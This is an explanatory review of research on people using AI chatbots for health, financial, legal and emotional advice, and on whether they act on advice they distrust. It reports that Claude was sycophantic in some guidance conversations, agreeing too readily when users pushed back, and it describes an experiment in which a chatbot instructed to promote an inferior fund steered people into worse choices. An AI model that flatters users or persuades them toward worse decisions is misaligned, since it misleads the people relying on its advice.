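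Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports far higher use than KFF does. It surveyed 1,007 adults from 16 to 20 January and reports that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. In KFF's poll a few weeks later, only 32% of adults had asked AI about health at all in the past year. Ohio State also reports that 62% use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, while KFF found that 27% of adults had used it to look up symptoms or general information about health conditions.

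Ohio State's percentages most likely refer only to people who use AI for health, in which case the 51% would be about one adult in six. OpenAI cites its own survey, in which three in five American adults had used AI for health in the past three months. That would be enough users for the 51% to describe all adults, but the other surveys found much less use.

Ohio State also found that the share of adults open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. This is consistent with the figure for decisions made without a professional, because people asked about AI in their care may think of software that a hospital uses. A patient can object to a program reading her scan but still ask ChatGPT about a rash.

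None of these figures shows how many people acted on advice they distrusted. Raynes and Maese suggest that many Americans are making healthcare decisions without full confidence in AI's accuracy, and their numbers support this. Since 14% of recent users skipped a visit and only 4% trusted AI strongly, at least 10% must have skipped a visit without strongly trusting AI. But all of them may have trusted it somewhat.

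If distrustful users had skipped visits as often as other users, those who skipped one would make up about 5% of recent users, or 2% of all adults. The true share is probably lower, because people are presumably less likely to act on advice they distrust. By comparison, 14% of adults used AI for health while distrusting it. Some of them may have relied on its advice in other ways, such as changing their diet, which may be more common among distrustful users than skipping a visit.

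In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although trust varied little between sources.

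So people in this sample were less inclined to act on a chatbot's advice than on advice from other sources they trusted about as much, which is the opposite of relying on AI despite distrust. But the group is small and used the chatbots available in early 2025 or earlier. A newer survey of about 8,000 adults by Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies, found that most people who asked chatbots about health acted on the answers, according to EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*.

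Surveys also can't easily show whether acting on the advice was a mistake. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. 11% said it had recommended something they thought was unsafe, and another 20% weren't sure whether it had. But a patient may wrongly believe that the test she avoided was unnecessary, and someone who doesn't notice that advice is dangerous won't report it. Experiments in which researchers know the right answer can test this better.

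### Privacy worries and uploaded records

The clearest evidence that people act despite their doubts is about privacy. KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, only somewhat lower than the 77% among all adults.

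Here the same people reported both worrying about a risk and taking it. But only a quarter of uploaders were "very concerned", and someone who is somewhat concerned may reasonably decide that an explanation of a test result is worth the risk. The result also rests on roughly 190 people, so it could easily be off by eight points or more.

Worry about privacy is also different from distrust of the advice. A patient who uploads her test results despite worrying about privacy may have no doubts about the explanation she gets.

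People can also limit what they share. In the June Pew survey, 26% of chatbot health users were not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. They could, for example, ask what a high potassium level means without saying whose it is. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that two in five AI users aged 50 and over have asked AI a health question, while 69% are not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool. These figures don't show that anyone shared information they were uncomfortable sharing.

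### Time, access and cost

Speed is the most common reason people give for asking AI about health. In the Gallup survey, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly, and in KFF's poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was getting quick information or support. Fewer people gave more specific reasons related to time. Gallup found that 42% wanted help outside business hours and 21% didn't have time to make an appointment. In KFF's poll, 28% of these users said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

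OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, they are closed for 73% of the week, so messages spread evenly over the week would produce about the same share. To show that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed, OpenAI would need to compare health conversations with conversations about other subjects.

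OpenAI also counted an average of more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Without knowing how many people in these places use ChatGPT, we can't tell whether those users ask about health more often than users elsewhere. The count itself is doubtful too, because OpenAI's state-by-state figures for a whole month add up to only about 555,000 messages.

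Surveys give better evidence on how access to care affects AI use. In Gallup's survey, 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't reach a doctor or other provider. In KFF's, 18% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. That share was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those 50 and over.

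Estimates of how much cost matters depend heavily on the question asked. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults, or about two thirds of chatbot health users, used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, but that doesn't mean they couldn't afford a doctor. Gallup found that 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% couldn't. The share of recent users who turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit was 32% in households with incomes below $24,000 a year and 2% in those with $180,000 or more.

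Some people had a doctor available but didn't want to speak to one. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent users had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

A person can have any of these reasons for using AI and still distrust its answers. But NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. Many users also choose AI partly because they believe its answers. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who used AI for health information said that at least a minor reason was that they felt its information was as reliable as a provider's, including 18% who called this a major reason.

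## How do people use chatbots for money, legal and emotional problems?

Fewer people consult AI about money, legal or emotional problems than about health. About 14% of American adults asked it for financial guidance in the past year and 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice, while about a third use them for health. It is harder to tell how many people who use AI for money, legal or emotional problems distrust its advice, because the main surveys on those topics don't report users' trust separately, as KFF did for health.

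### Money

In spring 2026, Gallup and the financial services firm Edward Jones asked Americans where they had looked for financial guidance and whose expertise they had confidence in. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three quarters of adults had sought guidance in the past year. Of these, 18% (about 14% of all adults) had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, but only 3% had a great deal.

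Fortune ran an Associated Press story on the survey as *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), with a headline adding that "another 70%" don't trust it. The 20% is a rounded share of the people who sought guidance, while the 70% is a share of all adults. Among all adults, 14% used AI for financial guidance and 30% have some confidence in it on money, so every user could have had some confidence in it. At least one adult in ten must have asked AI about money without having a great deal of confidence in it, but that is a much weaker finding than the headline suggests.

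Use and confidence also vary together by age. Roughly 20% of Generation Z adults had asked AI about money, compared with about 5% of baby boomers, and 32% had at least some confidence in it, compared with about 15% of boomers. This suggests that most people who ask AI about money have some confidence in it. In the NORC survey, about a third of those who used AI in their personal lives had little or no trust in its information. If the same share of those who asked AI about money distrusted it, they would make up about 5% of all adults.

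The survey also found a gap between trust and use for human advisers. Although 79% of adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, only 32% of those who sought guidance, or about 24% of all adults, had used one. More than half of all adults therefore had confidence in financial advisers but didn't consult one that year. There were about 30 users of financial advisers for every 100 adults with some confidence in them, compared with about 45 for AI.

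Trust only partly determines whom people ask for advice. A person may trust financial advisers but be unable to afford one, or have a question too small to justify the fee. Kemp sorts people by how well their finances support the life they want. Among those who sought guidance, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" had used a professional adviser, compared with 14% of the "financially stressed". The stressed were somewhat more likely to have used AI (21% against 15%) and much more likely to have asked their family (43% against 19%). Cost probably explains part of this, although Kemp notes that income and wealth don't fully account for who feels fulfilled.

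Much less is known about what people do with AI's financial advice. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of Canadian AI users ask it for financial advice and that 73% of those act on it, which would mean about 30% of Canadian AI users have acted on such advice. But acting on advice could mean cancelling a streaming subscription or moving a pension, and the figure doesn't separate people who trusted the advice from those who didn't.

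Surveys that banks pay for tend to report heavier use. According to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, a survey for the bank TD found that 77% of Generation Z and 30% of baby boomers use AI to make financial decisions. These are roughly four and six times the Gallup survey's figures. Someone who has a chatbot add up a budget might say that it helped with a decision but not consider it a source of guidance. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the TD sample may have included unusually many AI users.

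In the TD survey, 62% of respondents trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that people become less willing to use an AI as it does more on their behalf. A pollster could report either figure as the share of Americans who trust AI with money.

In company logs, people do ask chatbots what to do with their money, but these conversations are a small share of the total. Anthropic classified 11% of the conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives as financial. Those financial conversations made up less than 1% of all conversations. Some were about serious matters such as credit card debt. Anthropic also found that some people with legal, financial, health and parenting questions told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't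 reach or afford a professional.

### Legal problems

There is little data on how people use chatbots for legal problems. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned two reports on AI legal tools because it found very little research on how well the law protects the people who use them. One of the reports, *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), includes a survey of 1,000 people, but it mostly concerns what they expect from AI over the next 5 to 15 years. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors, has been studying consumers' actual experience of AI tools.

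The best figures on chatbot use come from a survey of 3,287 people in Britain, carried out in December 2025 and January 2026 by the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. That is 7% of everyone surveyed. Among people with a dispute, 26% of 18 to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot for this, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

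Even 16% may be too high for the whole population, because JUSTICE recruited its respondents through Prolific. The Oxford Internet Institute used the same website, and 93% of its sample had used a chatbot at some point. If the JUSTICE respondents were similar, most of those with a dispute had used a chatbot for something else but not for the dispute. One expert, talking about legal curiosity, told Keating and Gosling that AI had become "almost the public's first port of call". That may be true of idle questions about the law, but it doesn't describe what most people do when they have a legal problem.

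Only 6% of the 233 people who used a chatbot (about 14 people) relied on it alone. On average, chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help, including family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for other people with a dispute. They were less likely to have asked a solicitor (34% against 45%) but somewhat more likely to have used a legal advice helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. Chatbots may have replaced some solicitors, but chatbot users were also younger, and younger people may have smaller disputes or less money to spend on them.

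In the survey, 77 of the chatbot users agreed to share real conversations. Many had asked about their rights, for example over a deposit that a landlord wanted to keep. Others wanted help with writing. One person asked for a script to use on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

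Several people used the chatbot to check on their lawyers. One was unimpressed to learn that a solicitor handling a property purchase had verified a building's height on Google Maps, and wanted a second opinion. A question about trust in AI would miss this motive, because someone can have modest trust in a chatbot and still find it useful for checking a lawyer they trust less.

JUSTICE doesn't report how far these people trusted the answers. The nearest figure comes from Enock and Margetts, whose Oxford survey ran in the same month on the same website. On legal matters, 69% trusted information from chatbots at least somewhat (19% very much), compared with 97% for legal experts and 76% for friends and family. Since 16% of people with a dispute had used a chatbot, far more people in Britain seem to trust AI on the law than have used it for a legal problem. This is the reverse of the gap between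 distrust and reliance, although the two surveys questioned different people, and respondents can say they trust chatbots without acting on it.

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had sought legal advice from AI. A minority compared answers from several AI models, and some posted the advice on Reddit for others to judge before acting on it. Others acted because the answer looked like something a lawyer would write and because it reassured them. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit are unusual, so the study cannot show how common each approach is. It does show that people sometimes act on a chatbot's advice for reasons other than judging it to be accurate.

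### Chatbot-written lawsuits

Unlike surveys, American court records offer evidence of people acting on AI's help. A person who files a lawsuit drafted by a chatbot has relied on AI, even if they would tell a pollster they distrust it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share in which people represented themselves rose from a long-running average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

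Other things, such as higher legal fees, could have caused a rise in self-representation. But the rise occurred mainly in cases that need formulaic documents and not in more complex ones, as one would expect if chatbots had made the paperwork easier.

*The New Pro Se* ("pro se" means representing oneself in court) measured how closely the writing style of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, resembled that of AI. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a complaint as AI-drafted using complaints from before generative AI, so that they could subtract the share the method would flag by mistake. On this measure, people had used AI to draft 13.9% of the later complaints that weren't on a standard form. The share for all lawsuits may well be lower, because the sample covered civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other statutes, where self-representation had risen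 especially fast.

The AI-flagged complaints contained more citations and came more often from people filing for the first time. They succeeded no more often than other complaints by people without lawyers, and courts were more likely to dismiss them. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said that people who represent themselves still very rarely win. The higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because chatbots could also raise it by encouraging people with weak cases to sue.

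British courts have also become busier, but the evidence that AI is responsible is weaker. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) notes that claims in the county courts, which hear most civil cases in England and Wales, rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025. The charity warns that this is only a correlation. The starting point was unusually low, and courts were still recovering from the pandemic.

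None of these records contain the litigants' opinions of AI. Some litigants may have filed a chatbot's draft because they believed it was as good as a lawyer's, and others because they could not afford a lawyer and thought a doubtful draft was better than none. According to the Legal Services Board, about 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help, often because of cost.

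In the pilot that gave outside researchers access to Claude data, a Stanford University group found that people were most likely to bring consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions. Anthropic reports that across all the conversations the group studied, people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But a tenant who rewrites the opening of a chatbot's letter and keeps its legal argument is still relying on the chatbot for the most important part.

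### How many people use AI for emotional support?

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for these problems range from about a tenth to a third, mostly because researchers count different people and activities. Besides the Pew and Oxford surveys, the main source is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the census. The table compares the three surveys.

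| People surveyed | What counts | How often | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | Ever | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults | Companionship | Ever | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US chatbot users | Emotional support or advice | Ever | 20% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| UK weekly users | Personal and emotional support | Very often or occasionally | 31% | Enock and Margetts |
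| UK weekly users | Personal and emotional support | At all, even very rarely | 55% | Enock and Margetts |
| UK adults | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | In the past year | 33% | UK AI Security Institute |
| UK adults | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Daily | 4% | UK AI Security Institute |

The Oxford figure of 31% leaves out everyone who uses chatbots less than once a week. Enock and Margetts cite the Ipsos survey for the BBC, in which 35% of British adults used generative AI at least weekly. If 31% of them use it for personal support, that is about 11% of all British adults, almost the same as the 10% in the Pew survey. The true share would be somewhat higher, because some less frequent users must also ask for support.

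The Oxford question also gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal and emotional support, so someone who asked a chatbot whether to accept a job offer could have answered yes without wanting comfort. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", and some of its respondents may have taken "advice" just as broadly.

The institute's 33% is a share of all adults, so a different base can't explain why it is three times Pew's figure. Counting companionship as well as support explains little of the gap, because even if none of the 4% in Pew's survey who use chatbots for companionship also use them for support, the two groups total only 14%. The rest must come from including social interaction, counting anyone who had done any of these things at least once in a year, and differences between the countries and samples. The 33% could include a person who once chatted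 with an AI character out of curiosity. Only 8% did any of these things weekly.

### Do people trust the support they get?

The Oxford survey found that 90% trusted friends and family at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 78% for experts and 38% for chatbots. Only 10% trusted chatbots very much.

Other British surveys have produced both lower and higher figures. In YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at*, just 12% thought a chatbot would make a good therapist, and the same share thought it could give good relationship advice. Yet 41% of British participants in a Bournemouth University survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries said they would be happy to use AI for counselling, according to Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026). Different samples may explain part of the gap, but the surveys also measured different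 things. Someone facing months on a waiting list for therapy could be happy to use a chatbot in the meantime without thinking it a good therapist.

None of these surveys reports whether the people who seek emotional support from AI are the ones who trust it. In the Oxford survey, which comes closest, weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. By a rough calculation, nearly half of weekly users trusted chatbots at least somewhat on relationships, while 31% used them for personal support. Everyone who sought support could therefore have had some trust in the advice, though probably not all of them did.

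Differences between men and women are better evidence that attitudes and use can diverge. In the Oxford survey, men were about 7 points more positive about chatbots than women on a 100-point scale, and less worried about the risks. But among weekly users, men had 32% lower odds of using chatbots for personal support. Similarly, younger people were slightly more negative about chatbots overall, but younger weekly users were more likely to seek support from them. These are group averages, so the women who seek support may be the ones who worry least.

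### What the logs add

Conversations about feelings are a much smaller part of chatbot use than the surveys might suggest. Anthropic's study of Claude found that 2.9% of conversations were affective, meaning that people wanted emotional or personal support. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In the newer study of personal guidance, 12% of the guidance conversations were about relationships, which is about 0.7% of all conversations.

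These numbers are compatible with the surveys because the surveys measure the share of users, while the logs measure the share of conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 20 of those people discuss their feelings in three of their conversations. A survey would find that 20% of users seek emotional support, as Pew did, but the company's log would show 60 such conversations out of 2,000, or 3%. Claude's users may also differ from other chatbot users, so the close match in this example is partly luck.

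Some people depend on AI for company more than for advice. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. During one outage, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or low mood. These reactions show that people relied on the service, but they are weak evidence of whether those people would follow a character's advice. Members of the community are also likely to be among the service's most attached users.

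Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised users too readily, in 18% of guidance conversations where they objected and 9% where they did not. Someone who disputes the advice until the chatbot agrees, and then acts, has mostly followed their own opinion, though a survey would probably still count this as acting on AI advice.

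Anthropic's logs also contain a few hints about what happened after users received advice. Anthropic studied conversations that might weaken users' own judgement, most often those of people who repeatedly asked about personal and emotional decisions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice. Such conversations are rare, and people who come back to complain may be easier to spot in a log than people for whom the advice worked. For this small group, though, a trust rating given at the end of the chat would have been a poor guide to how they felt after following the advice.

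## Do people act on AI advice when researchers follow them up?

In a large British trial, three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. But 60% of those who had only chatted about a hobby said the same, so the first figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Experiments that record people's choices give better evidence, and they show that AI advice changes decisions, although people often move only part of the way towards it.

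### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

A company's chat logs don't show what people do after a conversation ends. To find out, the UK AI Security Institute ran a trial in July 2025 and contacted the participants again two to three weeks later. For the trial, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults through Prolific, in a sample that broadly matched the British census.

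Each participant chose a subject (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt tired or thought their career had stalled. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular AI models at the time. The researchers told them clearly that the advice came from an AI model and that they should treat it with caution. About 95% came back for the follow-up and reported whether they had taken the advice.

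The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. People in eight of the groups discussed their problem with a chatbot. These groups differed in whether the chatbot had minimal or detailed safety instructions, whether it gave general advice or specific steps, and whether it had personal information about the user, such as their age and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

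Across the eight groups with a personal problem, 75.6% of participants reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to eight percentage points. The other two variations had no clear effect.

The 75.6% figure may exclude people who said they had received no advice. The share who reported following the advice was lower in each subject, at 73.0% for people who discussed health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. These groups together cover most of the people who discussed a problem, so the overall figure must have a different denominator. If it does exclude people who said they had received no advice, the share who followed the advice, out of everyone who discussed a problem, would be closer to 70%.

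More than 60% of people reported following a chatbot's advice even when the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes.

The data support a weaker conclusion. The best estimate is that people were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, and the range of plausible values only just includes no change. Only seven people received advice in the highest-stakes category. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but 62% of those who described their problem as very severe still reported following it.

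### Why the hobby group matters

Some of the 75.6% who reported following the chatbot's advice might have done the same thing without it, so the figure may overstate how many people changed what they did because of the chatbot. The hobby group shows how easily people say they followed advice. The chatbot gave them about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most reported following it. A keen baker who gets a suggestion to try a new recipe may well try one within three weeks, but might have done so anyway.

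The same is true of personal problems. Someone who is told to go to bed earlier may already have been planning to. To measure how many people changed their behaviour because of the chatbot, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with the same problems who received no advice. The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't measure this either, because people with a health worry may be more motivated to act than people with a hobby, and they also received more advice per conversation.

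The well-being results also suggest that whether people say they followed the advice depends partly on who is answering. People who said they had followed it rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The difference was just as large in the hobby group. Overall, people felt slightly worse right after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Most participants therefore reported following advice that did not measurably improve their well-being more than talking about a hobby did.

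These findings all rely on people's own reports. Participants may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A 20-minute conversation can also contain many suggestions, and someone who tried just one could answer yes.

The trial also provides little evidence about how people respond to bad advice. A second AI model checked each of the chatbot's replies and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Most of the participants' problems were fairly mild, so few of those who followed the advice can have been harmed by relying on it too much. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and people may respond differently to newer ones.

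The main limitation for studying the gap between distrust and reliance is that the published analyses don't separate people who distrusted AI from people who trusted it. They do show that people who intended to follow the advice, and people with more experience of chatbots, were more likely to report following it. Luettgau and colleagues say they saw no evidence of algorithm aversion, but nobody in the trial received advice from a human, so the trial could not show whether people would have followed a human more.

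### Medical advice

A month-long trial at a large public hospital in China had the comparison group that the British trial lacked. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Among patients booked with the same doctors, they randomly chose half to have access to an AI chatbot before the appointment. The main outcomes were actions documented in hospital records. Patients who used the chatbot presumably knew it was AI.

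The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

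These averages include many patients who ignored the offer, because only 17% of those with access used the chatbot. If access made no difference to the other 83%, the whole change must come from the users:

effect on users = effect of access / share who used it = 4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

By the same calculation, using the chatbot raised testing by about 16 points. These effects are large, but they apply only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer. Those patients were more often young, male and employed.

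Doctors order tests and write prescriptions, so patients could not simply carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, which suggests that patients asked for something different or questioned the doctor's proposals. Doctors didn't change their general habits. Their patients without access to the chatbot received much the same care as patients whose doctors saw nobody with access.

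The trial also tested whether patients began to defer to the chatbot instead of the doctor. In surveys, patients with access were less satisfied with the visit and reported less intention to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors also described these patients as less compliant, though easier to talk to. But they were about as likely as other patients to keep appointments, buy their medicines and complete their tests. The survey samples were small and some of the estimates imprecise, so the drop in intended compliance is less certain than the changes in treatment.

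*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise poor AI medical advice. The researchers had GPT-3, a much older model, answer questions that people had sent to doctors on a health website, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people read a mixture of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They imagined themselves as the patient and rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted each answer and how likely they were to follow it.

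| Answer | Trust | Tendency to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. The differences in how likely people said they were to follow the answers could be due to chance. The study measured ratings and intentions in an imagined situation. Because nobody knew which answers came from AI, it can't show whether people follow an AI they distrust.

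Shekar and colleagues see this as overtrust in inaccurate answers, but the grading weakens their case. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians grading it chose "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been only doubtful. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas those who knew rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors'.

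In a further experiment, the researchers told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the true source. The labels mostly had little effect, though people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. This didn't happen with the less accurate AI answers.

### Legal advice

People also seem willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice, although the evidence comes from ratings. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), British participants read 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each participant saw ChatGPT's answers to half of the problems and lawyers' answers to the other half. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. These ratings measure something closer to intention than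 action, because the participants did not have the problems themselves.

Fifty people who didn't know the source of each answer gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller difference in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people who did know the source gave ChatGPT an average of 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, a difference that chance could easily produce.

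Naming the source therefore removed the preference for ChatGPT by making people more willing to act on the lawyers' advice, with a smaller increase for ChatGPT's. In the group that knew the source, ratings were 0.56 points higher for the lawyers and 0.19 points higher for ChatGPT. Knowing that a lawyer had written the advice may have reassured people. The evidence that naming the source had any effect is fairly weak, since the two groups were small and made up of different people.

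Confidence in legal advice is a poor guide to its quality. In one problem, a man's son asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and explained that the section prohibits causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer assumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. ChatGPT's answer is just as fluent as the lawyer's, and most readers couldn't tell which was right.

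The lawyers may also have been at a disadvantage. There were only three, all unpaid, and the researchers had asked them to be brief. A client who pays a solicitor can ask questions and would probably get a fuller answer.

### Financial advice

The clearest evidence of people acting on AI advice comes from experiments on money, because researchers can pay participants according to the results of their choices. The most recent of these experiments, however, measured only ratings and intentions. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to judge advice given to fictional people about their finances. Participants rated whether, in the person's place, they would trust the advice and feel comfortable following it.

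The researchers wrote three versions of each recommendation, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, without changing the facts or the advice. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw one that didn't, and some saw no label. The style affected their judgements more consistently than the label did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label. Since a chatbot can easily write like a financial planner, someone who says they distrust financial advice from AI might still find a chatbot's answer convincing.

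In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). Participants then saw a recommendation, which they knew came from an AI, and could change their choice. They could earn a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed.

Half of the participants received aggressive advice, which put more money into risky products, and the other half received conservative advice. This solves the problem with simply asking people whether they followed a chatbot. If they would have made the same choices anyway, the two groups should end up with similar portfolios. The researchers placed every portfolio on a line on which the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, and compared the groups:

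pass-through = average final position after aggressive advice − average final position after conservative advice

Pass-through was about 0.37, where 0 would mean that the advice made no difference and 1 would mean that the whole difference between the recommendations appeared in people's portfolios. Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of what it suggested. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

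People in this experiment combined the AI's judgement with their own, as participants in judge-advisor experiments usually do. Even with this partial reliance, a saver's choice of chatbot could affect how much risk they take in their pension, because the two recommendations came from two versions of GPT given the same information about the products. The advice changed the level of risk but made no detectable difference to how much return people could expect for that risk.

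Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer, whereas neither recommendation in the pension experiment was plainly wrong. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower management fee. Which fund was better depended on how much a person invested, but for any given amount, the same fund left the investor with more money however the market moved.

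Some participants chose without advice, while others first discussed the choice with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds. Compared with no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot therefore led at least roughly 29 of every 100 people advised to pick the worse fund to make a worse choice than they would have made alone. This is overreliance in the strict sense, and it can be measured here because some participants received no advice.

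Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. In one version, the researchers presented it as belonging to the investor's bank and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the decision. This gave participants a good reason to distrust its purpose, yet it influenced them about as much as the neutral version did. Some may not have become suspicious, so the result doesn't prove that they relied on advice they distrusted. Still, a plain warning about a conflict of interest may not be enough to make people discount the advice.

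The bank's chatbot had more influence than human advisers who earned a commission for promoting a fund. It raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants. People who reported working as financial advisers had more influence, but still less than the chatbot.

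Greubel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively. They base this partly on persuasiveness scores from GPT-5 mini, which also gave the advice and may have rated its own style of argument more highly.

### Personalised advice and repeated use

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation or recommendation, but many people return to the same chatbot, which may have access to what they told it before. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI model on five consecutive days. One group's model had no personal information, a second group's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long survey that everyone filled in beforehand.

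After each conversation, participants rated how much they accepted the model's advice and how likely they were to act on it. These ratings measure intentions, and the researchers did not check what people did in their relationships. The ratings rose over the five days in all three groups. In the group without personalisation, they rose by about 0.3 points in total, and participants also came to see the model as more competent and useful.

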